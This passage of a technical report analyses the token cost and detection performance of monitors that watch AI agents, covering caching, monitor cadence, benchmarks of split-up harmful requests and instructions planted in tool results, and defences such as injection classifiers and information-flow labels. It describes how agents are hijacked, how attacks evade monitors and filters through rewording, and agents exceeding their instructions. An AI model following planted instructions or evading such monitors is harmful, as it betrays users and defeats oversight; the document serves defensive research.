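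The costs so far are what customers pay, but a provider that runs its own monitor pays for hardware instead. Diogo argues that cache reads cost the provider almost nothing. The input price covers the computation in prefill, and the output price covers the memory traffic in decode, when the chip reads the whole cache. When the agent stops to run a tool, the cache stays where it is, so the next call doesn't have to recompute the old text. In Diogo's view, the charge for cache reads therefore makes the customer pay again for something the output price already covers.

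Diogo supports this with two observations. Cache reads do not count toward the limits on how much input a customer may send to Claude in a given time, which suggests that they use little of the capacity those limits protect. OpenAI also cached prompts automatically for more than a year without charging for writes, and introduced a premium of 1.25 times only with GPT-5.6. Anthropic later cut the price of Sonnet 5.5's cache reads from $0.20 to $0.10 per million tokens, which also supports this. But prices also respond to competition, so they are indirect evidence about costs.

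Storage is the weakest part of the argument. Idle data uses no computation, but it takes up memory that other sessions need. *Capture the lifecycle* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a context of 258,000 tokens needs 93 gigabytes of cache on GLM-4.7, a large open-weight model. At that rate, the example session would end with 72 gigabytes of cache, most of the memory of an H100 GPU. Servers can move idle caches to cheaper memory, but that space also runs out. When Fu and colleagues replayed three agent workloads on a cluster of 12 GPUs, two existing cache managers achieved average hit rates of 28% and 40%, although 83% was possible. The cache managers kept data from finished contexts, which at times filled more than a third of the cache. They also threw out data that other sessions were about to use, so that text had to be processed again.

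Google charged $4.50 per million tokens per hour to keep a context cache in January 2026, according to Lumer and colleagues. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the median time between the starts of calls in automatic tool loops is about 8.3 seconds, so a session of 200 calls would last about 28 minutes. With an average of 100,000 tokens in the cache, storage would cost about 21 cents at Google's price. Keeping the final 200,000 tokens overnight, for 12 hours, would cost $10.80. Google's storage charge thus depends on how long the cache is kept, while Anthropic charges customers according to how often they use it.

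The figures on memory traffic mostly support Diogo. By Erdil's figures for Mistral Large 2, reading the cache during generation costs about 24 cents over the example session, while a customer of Opus 5 would pay $1.00 for the output. In the busiest sessions that Zheng and colleagues studied, generation took 76% of the total service time, including waiting. But the output price of Opus 5 is the same at every context length, while each generated token requires 200 times as much memory traffic at 200,000 tokens as at 1,000. If output prices cover the average case, sessions with very long contexts may still cost more than they bring in, and a charge on cache reads is one way to recover the difference.

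The argument also leaves out the attention of new input to the cached text. In a model of width 8,192, this attention takes about twice as much arithmetic over the example session as the weights do. If a price of $5 per million tokens covers the provider's cost for new input in a short context, where attention is minor, the extra attention adds at most about $2 to the provider's cost for the session.

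Caching does not reduce the work of tokenising. Widely used servers such as vLLM must convert the full text of a request into tokens before they can look for a match in the cache, so they tokenise 20.1 million tokens over the example session. Chung and colleagues tested two models with up to about 100,000 tokens of cached context and 256 new tokens appended. For long inputs in large batches, tokenising took up to about 80% of the time before the first output token. Tokenising runs on ordinary processors, which cost far less than GPUs, so it adds little to the expense. But it adds delay, and on servers with too few processor cores the delay was long enough for requests to time out. A monitor that must approve an action before it takes effect would pass that delay on to the agent.

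Adding up storage, memory traffic and extra attention gives about $2.50 for the example session. The figures come from different models and mix costs with prices, so the sum is only a rough guide. It is well above zero, but only a quarter of the $9.95 that an Opus 5 customer pays for cache reads. It is much closer to the $3.98 price of the same reads on the newer Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Diogo is probably right that the standard read price has been several times the cost, and wrong that the cost is close to zero in long sessions.

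### What this means for the two kinds of monitor

A cumulative monitor receives the whole transcript so far at every check. If the provider keeps the monitor's cache between checks, the provider pays to process the new tokens, to compute their attention to the old ones and to hold the cache in memory. For the example session, that is probably a few dollars on a large model and much less on a small one. The $100.50 figure does not apply here because it is for a monitor that processes the whole transcript afresh at every call.

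For a provider, memory may be a tighter limit than money. A monitor that runs on a different model from the agent needs its own cache, because models cannot use one another's keys and values. Even if the monitor checks less often, the provider must either keep the monitor's cache in memory between checks, which leaves less room for paying customers' caches, or discard it and process the transcript again. A monitor that runs on the agent's own model could share the agent's cache, but it would be less independent of the agent.

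A customer who runs a monitor pays list prices and cannot see which cache entries the provider has kept. A cumulative monitor on Opus 5 that checked the example session at every call would add about $11.20 plus the cost of its verdicts, roughly doubling the bill. That price depends on where the cache mark is placed in the monitor's prompt. Monitor prompts often end with a question, such as whether the latest action is safe, and at the next check new transcript text takes the question's place. Anthropic's automatic caching puts its mark after the last block, which here is the question, so no later request matches the cached entry. The customer then pays the write premium on the full transcript at every check, and the monitor costs $125.63 instead of $11.20. The customer can avoid this by manually placing the mark at the end of the transcript, before the question.

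The monitor must also check at least every five minutes, or the customer must pay for the longer cache. When the cache works, the monitor's re-reading does not count against customers' rate limits, which helps those with many agents. Caching errors rarely produce a message, so the customer should look at the provider's count of cache-read tokens during the first monitored sessions. In a run like the example session, these tokens should make up about 99% of the monitor's input. A much lower share means that the customer is paying to process the same transcript repeatedly.

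## Choosing how much the monitor reads and how often

A cumulative monitor that checks the example session at every call takes in as many tokens as the agent does. An operator can reduce that number by having the monitor read less at each check or check less often. Either choice also changes what the monitor can catch, so the operator has to weigh the tokens saved against the harm the monitor would miss.

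### A formula for the monitor's cost

Pramod and colleagues give the cost of monitoring one session with a language model as the sum of two terms:

cost = p_in × (tokens in the view, summed over all checks) + p_out × N × (tokens in the verdict, summed over all checks)

Here p_in and p_out are the monitor's prices per input and output token, and N is the number of verdicts it samples at each check. A model may score the same text differently from one sample to the next, so Pramod and colleagues averaged five samples when they ran the models themselves.

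A per-message monitor reads each message once, so over T calls that each add t tokens, it reads tT tokens, the length of the transcript. Doubling the number of calls doubles its input. A cumulative monitor rereads the whole transcript so far at every check. If it checks after every call, its input totals tT(T + 1)/2 tokens, the same quadratic total as the agent's. Checking only at every tenth call divides that total by about ten, but doubling the number of calls still nearly quadruples it.

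Even a cumulative monitor can keep the total number of tokens it reads linear in the length of the transcript if it waits for the transcript to double in length before each new check. In the example session, it would check at calls 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, and read 255,000 tokens in total. This total is always less than twice the length of the transcript at the last check. But if the agent emails the supplier's contract to a stranger at call 100, the monitor will not read that call until call 128.

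The formula leaves out the monitor's instructions, which the monitor reads at every check. If the instructions are 2,000 tokens long, a per-message monitor would read 400,000 tokens of them over the example session, twice the length of the transcript, although caching removes most of that cost. The formula also counts the input cost only once per check, however many verdicts the monitor samples. This is correct for a server that returns several samples per request, but a customer whose provider returns only one must send the transcript five times to get five verdicts. For a cached cumulative monitor on Claude Opus 5, that raises the input cost of the example session from $11.20 to $51.40.

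### The example session under five designs

The table compares the input cost of five designs in token equivalents. A token at the full input price counts as 1, a cache write as 1.25 and a cache read as 0.1, which are Anthropic's rates for most models. The last column uses the Opus 5 price of $5 per million tokens and assumes caching wherever it helps.

| View and cadence | Uncached (millions) | Cached (millions) | Input cost on Opus 5 |
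|---|---|---|---|
| Each message once | 0.20 | no saving | $1.00 |
| Full transcript, every call | 20.10 | 2.24 | $11.20 |
| Full transcript, every tenth call | 2.10 | 0.44 | $2.20 |
| Last 20,000 tokens, every call | 3.81 | little saving | $19.05 |
| Last 20,000 to 39,000 tokens, every call | 5.52 | 0.98 | $4.89 |

The fourth design, a sliding window, costs more than sending the full transcript, even though the monitor receives less than a fifth as many tokens. From call 21 on, the window drops its oldest 1,000 tokens at each step, so the prompt's transcript starts at a different place every time. The cache matches text only from the beginning, so every check costs full price for all 20,000 tokens. With a cumulative monitor, everything except the newest 1,000 tokens costs a tenth of that price.

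The window's total cost grows linearly while the full transcript's grows quadratically, so the window eventually becomes cheaper. In thousands of token equivalents, the window costs 20T − 190 over T calls, once T is at least 20, and the cached full transcript costs 0.05T² + 1.2T. Checking the full transcript costs more than checking the window from call 189 onward, but its total cost doesn't overtake the window's until about call 366. On Claude Opus 5.5, where a cache read costs 0.05 times the input price, this happens at about call 741. On Claude Fable 5.2, at 0.025 times, it would happen at about call 1,491, but by then the transcript would no longer fit in the model's one-million-token context window.

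The last design in the table avoids the problem by moving the start of the window only once every 20 calls. Between moves, the view grows from 20,000 to 39,000 tokens, and the monitor reads most of it from the cache. The design's cost still grows linearly, and it is cheaper than the cached full transcript in sessions of more than about 50 calls. An operator who wants a bounded view should therefore move the window in large steps.

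Any window eventually loses text that the monitor may need. The supplier's web page arrives at call 40 and the agent sends the email at call 100, when neither window still contains the page. The user's original request is also gone, so the monitor cannot tell whether the user asked for the email. Keeping the request at the front of the prompt, before the window, solves this second problem and adds little computation because the request's text never changes.

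A per-message monitor's verdicts can cost more than its reading. Opus 5 charges five times as much for output as for input, so writing 100 tokens at each of 200 checks costs as much as 0.1 million input tokens. With five samples per check, that rises to 0.5 million, two and a half times the cost of reading every message once.

### Why monitoring can cost a constant share

A cumulative monitor with the agent's view, cadence and caching has an input bill that follows the same formula as the agent's. If the agent's model has an input price p_a and the monitor's has p_m, the two bills are

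agent: p_a × [w × tT + r × tT(T − 1)/2]

monitor: p_m × [w × tT + r × tT(T − 1)/2]

where w and r are the write and read multiples. Everything in the brackets cancels, so the monitor's input costs p_m/p_a times as much as the agent's, however long the session. A monitor on Claude Sonnet 5.5 adds 50% to the input bill of an agent on Opus 5.5, whether the agent makes 20 calls or 800. Both bills grow quadratically, and an operator who can pay for a long session on Opus 5.5 can have all of it monitored for half as much again, plus the cost of the verdicts.

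The share changes if the two models have different cache discounts. Opus 5 has a lower input price than Fable 5.2 ($5 against $8 per million tokens), so an Opus 5 monitor on a Fable 5.2 agent starts at 63% of the agent's input bill. But cache reads cost two and a half times as much on Opus 5, and after 200 calls the monitor's bill is 187% of the agent's. For long sessions, the operator should compare the models' cache-read prices.

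The higher price of Claude Haiku 5.5 for prompts over 100,000 tokens also raises the monitor's cost relative to the agent's. Monitoring an Opus 5 agent with it costs 2% of the agent's input bill over the first 100 calls, 7.8% over the first 200 and close to 10% in very long sessions.

The monitor's cost also stops being a constant share of the agent's when the agent compacts its history and the monitor does not. Suppose an agent on Opus 5 makes 1,000 calls and compacts its context every 200. Ignoring the short summaries, its input costs about $56. A monitor on the same model that kept the entire transcript would cost $256, and by the end the transcript would fill its context window. The monitor can restore the constant share by restarting from the agent's summary, but then it relies on the agent it is supposed to check.

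Finally, the argument assumes that the monitor doesn't change the session's length. Blocked actions lead to retries, which add calls, but advice can make an agent more efficient. In *Cadence* (2026), a model watched coding agents and gave them strategic guidance. With one agent program, this approach used the fewest tokens per task of the methods compared. That monitor helps with the task rather than looking for harm, so a safety monitor may not bring the same saving.

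### What the extra reading buys

Chen, Joshi and colleagues made an early case for cheap cumulative monitoring in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. Their monitor reads all the user's requests so far, estimates the probability of a harmful goal after each one, and stops the session when the estimate passes a threshold. In tests on ten models, small models with well-designed prompts did better than reasoning models and cost a fraction as much. The test data contained only user requests and no agent actions.

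Pramod and colleagues extended those requests into full sessions and added a second threat, planted instructions. Their benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic transcripts:

- 1,165 sessions built from Chen and colleagues' split-up requests, half of them harmful;
- 582 harder versions with unrelated harmless requests mixed in;
- 1,644 copies in which the agent refuses to continue;
- 2,828 sessions in which a tool result contains a planted instruction, which the agent follows in two-thirds of them.

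Of the 17 monitor configurations tested, 14 used prompted language models and three used ready-made safety classifiers. Each prompted monitor scored suspicion from 1 to 10 at every check, and a session's overall score was its highest. The main measure is AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful sessions caught against the share of harmless ones flagged as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half.

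AUC gives weight to thresholds nobody would use, such as one that flags most harmless sessions. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore measures only the part of the curve where the monitor flags at most 20% of harmless sessions. Pramod and colleagues instead report the share of harmful sessions caught when the monitor may flag up to 10% of harmless ones. The table gives both measures for four monitors running on Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google.

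| What the monitor receives and judges | Split-up requests: AUC | Caught | Planted instructions: AUC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest agent message; the action | 0.90 | 78% | 0.92 | 82% |
| Full transcript; the overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 0.52 | cannot meet the limit |
| Full transcript; the newest action | 0.95 | 94% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Quotes a first model picks from the transcript | 0.95 | 93% | 0.99 | 99.5% |

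On split-up requests, a monitor that reads only the newest message misses 22% of harmful sessions, while a cumulative monitor, which reads everything, misses 4%. That difference is larger than their AUCs of 0.90 and 0.96 suggest. The cumulative monitor had the higher AUC on all nine models that ran both designs, by 0.033 to 0.089.

For detecting planted instructions, what the monitor judges matters more than how much text it reads. The second and third monitors in the table read the same full transcript, but the one that judges overall intent does little better than guessing. Although the benchmark's harmless sessions exaggerate the gap between the two, judging only the newest action works on both threats. It also takes fewer checks, because the monitor no longer scores messages from the user and the tools.

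The full transcript also helps a monitor that judges actions catch planted instructions, raising the share caught from 82% to 99.7%. This is probably because an email to a stranger looks ordinary until the monitor can compare it with what the user asked for. If so, the user's request and the newest action alone might provide most of the improvement.

Small models did well on only one of the two threats. The smallest monitor, with 2 billion parameters, kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on split-up requests when it received the full transcript, which supports the earlier finding of Chen, Joshi and colleagues. On planted instructions, the AUC of the action-judging monitor fell from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with 2 billion.

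Allowing a monitor to flag 10% of harmless sessions is generous. Pramod and colleagues also tried a limit of 2%. The first three monitors in the table were each tested on two threats, and in five of those six cases no threshold could meet the 2% limit because too many harmless sessions had received the highest possible score.

### Whether the flag comes in time

A correct flag can still be useless if it arrives after the harm, so Pramod and colleagues also measure timing. They mark the message in which the agent first commits to a harmful act and the message in which it carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between these two messages.

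In one 72-message session, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects stolen passwords, logs in to the victims' company portal and, at message 68, sends the company's financial data to the attacker. The monitor earns credit if it first flags the session between messages 25 and 68. A first flag on the draft counts as early, and one at message 71 counts as late.

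By this measure, the monitors do much worse on split-up requests. The action-judging cumulative monitor catches 94% of harmful sessions but gets timing credit on only 43%. The best design, which scores selected quotes, reaches 50%. These figures are optimistic because the thresholds were chosen on the same sessions used for the test. With thresholds chosen on separate sessions, the quote-based monitor averages 36%, the per-message monitor averages 33%, and the action-judging cumulative monitor, despite its advantage in detection, averages 26%.

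Most uncredited flags are early, which is the better kind of error. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were on preparation for the harm, such as drafting the phishing message or searching for a target's passwords. Only one involved no harmful content. An operator who wants to stop harmful projects early might welcome many of these flags.

Early flags are harder to justify when the agent would have refused anyway. The action-judging cumulative monitor on Gemma flagged 47% of the transcripts where the agent refused before doing anything harmful, and the per-message monitor flagged 28%. An agent that often refuses harmful requests would therefore cause more unnecessary flags than you would expect from the 10% limit.

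With planted instructions, the action-judging cumulative monitor gets timing credit on 95% of sessions, but only because it checks every agent message. Harm follows commitment so quickly that a monitor checking every tenth call would have about a 10% chance of checking in time. Checking every tenth call has a low price in the cost table, but it provides very little protection against planted instructions.

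The same number of checks works better when they are reserved for risky actions. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code, for example, checks only riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests. If 20 of the example session's 200 calls were risky and spread evenly, checking only those would also use 0.44 million token equivalents, and the monitor would check the email before it was sent. The operator must decide in advance which kinds of action count as risky, and the monitor won't check harmful actions of any other kind.

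Checks also take time. In *MCAIR* (2026), language models that judged short agent sessions took about one to three seconds per verdict. At that speed, if the agent had to wait for each check, 200 checks would add between 3 and 10 minutes to the example session, which would otherwise last about 28 minutes.

Frequent checks also cause more false alarms. Anthropic's monitor blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool requests. At that rate, if errors were independent, 55% of sessions with 200 checks would have at least one false block. Claude Code makes this tolerable by telling the agent why it was blocked and letting it try another way. The session stops and waits for a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

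### Reasoning before the score

The output term of the formula grows quickly if the monitor reasons at length. Pramod and colleagues compared four prompts from Chen, Joshi and colleagues with versions that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the score. On Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the reasoning versions used 38 to 113 times as many output tokens and lowered the AUC on split-up requests by 0.004 to 0.024. On Gemma, they used 49 to 80 times as many tokens and raised the AUC by 0.013 to 0.036.

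The multiples are large partly because the plain prompts ask only for a number, while the reasoning versions could use up to 600 output tokens per sample. A monitor on Opus 5 that used the full limit for five samples at each of 200 checks would write 600,000 tokens. Those would cost $15, more than the $11.20 for reading the full transcript at every call. Long reasoning might still help with the few actions that a quick check flags, but the experiment gives little reason to pay for it at every check.

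Reasoning can also break a monitor without any error message. When Qwen3.6 ran in its default thinking mode, it used up its output limit before it reached a score. The software recorded the lowest score each time this happened, so one monitor's AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500 and its number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10. An operator can check for this failure by counting distinct scores, without knowing which sessions were harmful.

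### How far synthetic transcripts can be trusted

One Gemma model wrote all the new agent messages and simulated the new tool results. For the split-up requests, the model was given the harmful goal, so its text may contain clues that real sessions would not. Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 harmful sessions without giving the model the goal, and the monitor's AUC hardly changed (0.881 against 0.885). This rules out the most obvious leak but not subtler ones. Language models marked where the harm begins in the split-up sessions, and two different models marked the same message in 27 of 40 sessions.

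Training on synthetic data can still help a model judge real sessions. *ATBench* (2026) raises the same worry about clues left by the generator, but it also reports that training a small model on 2,000 generated sessions improved the model's safety judgements on a separate benchmark built from records of real agents.

The transcripts are also short. The Gemma model wrote about 1,400 tokens per session for the main set of split-up requests, compared with 200,000 tokens in the example session. Re-reading such a short transcript takes almost no compute, and the results cannot show whether a cumulative monitor would do as well with a very long one.

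Real attackers can also adapt to the monitor. When Pramod and colleagues had a model reword harmful sessions to avoid detection, at most 5 of 40 escaped, but the rewording could not change what the agent did. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, where the agent itself is the attacker and its attacks are designed to evade detection. There, a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor allowed to flag 1% of harmless sessions never caught 20 of the 40 attacks in ten attempts each. The benchmark's detection rates are better for comparing monitor designs than for predicting how much harm a monitor will stop.

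Tests of Anthropic's deployed monitor give similar reason for caution. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, but 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The two sets contain different kinds of behaviour and the second is small, so the gap cannot be attributed to synthetic data alone. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

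### Showing the monitor less

Removing the less useful parts of the transcript can save money without harming detection. Suppose a monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, as Anthropic's does, and the model writes 200 of the 1,000 tokens that each call adds. Even if all 200 belonged to tool requests, the monitor's input would grow only a fifth as fast as the transcript. The cost of checking it at every call would still be quadratic, but a fifth as large, at about 0.45 million token equivalents with caching, or $2.24 on Opus 5. That is about the same as showing the monitor the full transcript at every tenth call, but it leaves no gaps between checks.

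Anthropic also used real dangerous actions to test showing the monitor more or less of the transcript. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the monitor worse, possibly because a shorter transcript is easier to judge. Showing only the tool requests produced the fewest misses, but the monitor then blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for. Cutting the user's messages is therefore a poor way to save tokens. In its August 2026 update, Anthropic describes the monitor's overhead as a small number of extra tokens per tool request and stops charging most Claude Code subscribers for it.

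A summary can further shorten what the monitor reads. In *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), one model reads a finished session and writes a factual account of the agent's actions, called a ledger. A second model then checks the ledger against a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user did not mention. The first model does not see the rules, so the second can check the same ledger against rules that an organisation adopts later.

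The researchers tested the idea on 900 sessions from three benchmarks. In the benchmark with the longest sessions, checking one rule took about 2,100 tokens with the ledger, compared with about 30,000 with the original transcript. Writing the ledger took about 32,000 tokens, so the method saved tokens from the second rule onward. Checking eight rules took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens in total, compared with 240,000 for rereading the transcript for each rule.

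Reading the ledger instead of the full transcript did not reduce accuracy overall. The ledger reader did significantly better than the same model with the full transcript on four of eight sets of rules, and the other four showed no significant difference. On rules that combined several facts, it reached an AUC of 0.777, compared with 0.706 for the same model and 0.713 for a larger one, both with the full transcript. Most of that gain came from the rule about unmentioned recipients. The ledger reader did poorly on rules about the content of messages and on sessions with long output from computer screens, because the ledger writer had left out details that the rules depended on.

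The comparison with rereading leaves out caching. If an operator puts the transcript before the rule in the prompt and checks all eight rules within a few minutes, rereading uses about 58,000 token equivalents, little more than the ledger does. The fivefold saving applies when rules arrive days or weeks apart and the transcript is no longer in the cache.

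## Checking what the agent reads on arrival and keeping a record

A monitor can also examine each piece of text once, as it enters the agent's context, and keep a record for later checks. Its total work then grows in proportion to the amount of text, as a per-message monitor's does. The contents of the record limit what later checks can find.

### Scanning each tool result once

Suppose that in the example session the model writes 200 of the 1,000 tokens each call adds, and the tools return the other 800. Scanning every tool result once means reading 160,000 tokens. At input prices, that costs 80 cents on Claude Opus 5 and less than 2 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5, not counting the scanner's own instructions.

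An injection classifier estimates the probability that a passage contains instructions aimed at an AI system. Developers train it on passages with and without planted instructions, and the operator chooses the score at which it flags a passage. Some classifiers first convert the passage into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) lists TaskTracker among its defences, which instead compares the model's internal activations before and after the model reads the passage.

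A sanitizer goes further and rewrites each tool result to remove the instructions before the agent sees it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested one on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which researchers plant instructions. In the median task, the agent and sanitizer together used 2.67 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent but 0.51 times as many input tokens. The input probably fell because the rewritten results were shorter and the agent re-sent them at every later call. If the results in the example session did not shrink, rewriting all 160,000 tokens on Opus 5 would cost $4.00, five times as much as reading them.

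Neither method is reliable against a careful attacker. *APPA* (2026) warns that such filters remain vulnerable to paraphrase, and an instruction worded as a routine business procedure has got past one such detector. A scan on arrival also can't show whether the agent acted on the text, because it runs before the agent could do so.

A scanner that processes one result at a time also cannot detect harmless pieces that become harmful in combination. One supplier's page might give an address for "document exchange", and another page on the same site might ask customers to share their current terms before requesting a quote. Each is ordinary, but together they could lead the agent to send out the contract. Scanning every pair of the 200 results in the example session would mean reading 19,900 pairs, or about 32 million tokens, which is more than a cumulative monitor reads. Scanning every group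 of three would require far more tokens.

### How source labels work

Another approach is to record where text came from instead of judging what it means. In information-flow control, every piece of data carries labels, and anything derived from that data inherits them. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. A result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read it.

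Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that answers email for a user called Alex. Priya sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco wrote to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read anything it writes, because Alex is the only person allowed to read both emails. The system therefore stops the agent from replying to Marco without approval.

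Costa and colleagues built these rules into FIDES, an agent system from Microsoft. For the task of comparing three suppliers' prices and emailing a summary to Alice, it would work as follows:

1. The user's request enters the context with a trusted label.
2. The agent fetches the suppliers' pages, which the tool labels untrusted. Adding them to the context would make the whole context untrusted, so FIDES stores the pages in variables and shows the agent's model only the variables' names.
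3. The model asks a second, quarantined model to compare the prices and write a summary. The quarantined model can read the pages but has no tools. FIDES stores its summary in another untrusted variable.
4. The agent's model requests an email to Alice with that variable as the body.
5. Ordinary code checks the labels before the email goes out. The decision to send it and the choice of recipient both came from a trusted context, so the policy can allow it even though the body is untrusted.

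The hidden comment could still make the quarantined model report a false price, but it cannot make the agent's model email the contract, because that model never reads the comment. The agent's model may open a variable and read a page in full, but then the context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks the contract email. A strict policy would also block the email to Alice unless a person approved it. As a compromise, FIDES can limit the quarantined model's output to a yes or no, or one item from a fixed list, which leaves an attacker little room to insert instructions.

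Checking a label takes no tokens, and one label can cover a context of any length. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework. An experimental version in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, keeps one label for the context and updates it after every tool result.

### What labels cost in tasks and tokens

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks each design completed when not under attack.

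| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Label checks cut the ordinary agent's average completion rate across the four areas from 84% to 42%, while FIDES with the checks averaged 50%. The checks also cut successful attacks from 152 to none. With the checks turned off, FIDES allowed 21 attacks because its model could still open the variables and read the planted text. A stricter design, whose model could never open the variables, allowed none even without checks but completed fewer tasks.

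The policy is meant to block some of the lost tasks, such as reading a file and making the payments it lists. Others failed because GPT-4o used the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with label checks grew from 8 to 16 points. Current models would therefore probably lose fewer tasks than the table shows.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons with an undefended agent are unfair because in practice people must approve that agent's risky actions. Their version tells the model about the labels and lets it ask the user to vouch for a document. If a trusted colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of ten actions. This version completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and needed up to 1.9 times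 fewer approvals overall.

Rules about particular actions and their arguments pose a stronger challenge to labels. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the agent completed 62.5% of tasks under such rules, compared with 33.2% under the FIDES policy. Attack success was similar, at 0.9% with the rules and 0.6% with FIDES. This suggests that much of the loss in task completion comes from treating everything in a context as equally suspect.

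The extra model calls can also use many more tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports 51.7 million input tokens for FIDES on 17 desktop tasks, compared with 1.8 million for an undefended agent. The comparison exaggerates the overhead because the defended agents could try each task up to five times, but even a fifth of the FIDES total would be almost six times the undefended agent's total.

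More measurements exist for CaMeL, a related system in which the model writes a program from the user's request and an interpreter tracks where every value came from. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, CaMeL's input was 2.8 times that of an undefended agent. In tests of their own defence, He and colleagues found that CaMeL's input was 3.9 times as high with a Llama model and 10.6 times with a Gemini model. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. It stopped all but 20 of 13,935 attacks, but it completed only 24.9% of tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defence, and used 3.3 times as many tokens. With one model, 68% of runs never produced a working program.

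Xu and colleagues' own system shows that strong protection doesn't have to use more tokens. The model commits to its emails, payments and other changes before it reads any outside text. Code then allows each action only if the recipient, amount or similar detail appears in the user's request. No attack succeeded, and the system used 17,100 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent. However, it completed only 28.1% of tasks. If the user names a recipient without giving an address, the system has to ask for confirmation, and the test counted every confirmation request as a failure.

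These tasks are all short, and labels will probably cause more trouble in long sessions. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) study label creep, in which labels spread through a system and increasingly restrict what it can do. If the agent reads the supplier's page directly at call 40 of the example session, its context stays untrusted for the remaining 160 calls. The operator can hide the page, ask a person to vouch for it or start a fresh context, but a longer session will usually need more of these interventions.

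Labels also show only that one piece of data could have affected another, so the agent's reply to Marco might contain no sales figures. Labels can also miss leaks, because Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers data that moves directly into an action, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent visits a public website only when a confidential file contains a certain clause, anyone who sees the visit can infer that the clause is there.

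### Checking whether confidential text has left

A label is not exact enough to answer some questions. Suppose an operator wants to know whether the agent has sent out any eight consecutive words from a confidential file it read. As the agent reads the file, the monitor computes a hash, a short number used as a fingerprint, for every run of eight words and stores it in an index. When the agent sends a message, the monitor hashes each eight-word run in the message and looks up the hashes in the index.

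Each word read or sent requires about the same small amount of work, so the total work grows linearly with the number of words. The index takes more memory as the session grows, but it stays small in practice. If all 160,000 tokens of tool results in the example session were confidential, the index would hold about 120,000 hashes of 8 bytes each, or roughly one megabyte, while the KV cache for the same session can take 72 gigabytes on a large model. The index would miss passwords and account numbers shorter than eight words, so those need a separate index.

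No record of fixed size could do the same job for every file. Suppose a company has n customers and a confidential file lists those who are behind on their payments. The agent reads the file and later sends a list of customers to an outsider. The monitor must decide whether the two lists share any customers, which computer scientists call the set-disjointness problem.

There are 2ⁿ possible confidential lists. If the monitor's record has fewer than n bits, at least two lists must produce the same record. Some customer is on one of those lists but not the other. If the agent sends out only that customer's name, the monitor has the same information in both cases and must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. The record therefore needs at least n bits.

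Even a monitor that may be wrong a third of the time needs a record whose size is proportional to n. If it reads the file p times and keeps a record of s bits, p × s must still be at least some constant fraction of n, so extra readings can shrink the record only in proportion. The same limit applies to a fixed-state model, which compresses everything it has read into a memory of constant size.

This result rules out a record of fixed size, but a sufficient record can still be small. For 100,000 customers, 100,000 bits is only 12.5 kilobytes. A small record is also enough if the operator chooses the question in advance. For example, one bit can record whether the agent has ever emailed anyone outside the company. A confidentiality label also takes little space, because it records only whether the context contains any confidential material. Using it therefore also blocks messages that contain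 none.

### Why paraphrase may require re-reading

The hash index fails when the agent rewords what it read. For example, a contract might grant "a discount of eight per cent on orders above 500 units", and the agent might write that the current supplier takes 8% off large orders. The two share no run of eight words, so the index finds no match.

An index of embeddings can find passages with similar meanings, and its size also grows linearly. But a sentence that combines facts from several passages may not closely resemble any of them. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested NeuroTaint, which traces outside data into later actions, on a benchmark built for the purpose. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the cases in which data had travelled from a source to an action, while FIDES found 54.0%. Most of the cases NeuroTaint missed involved changes of wording or transfers between sessions.

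The more thorough option is to give a language model the confidential text again whenever the agent sends something. If the contract has 20,000 tokens and the agent sends 20 messages, the monitor reads the contract 20 times, or 400,000 tokens in total. With caching, that costs about 32 cents on Opus 5. The cost becomes quadratic only if the amount of confidential text and the number of outgoing messages both grow with the session. Nobody has proved that detecting paraphrase always requires this much re-reading, but no known index can answer every later question about meaning. The monitor can at least use labels to find which files to read again.

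### When the agent forgets and the monitor does not

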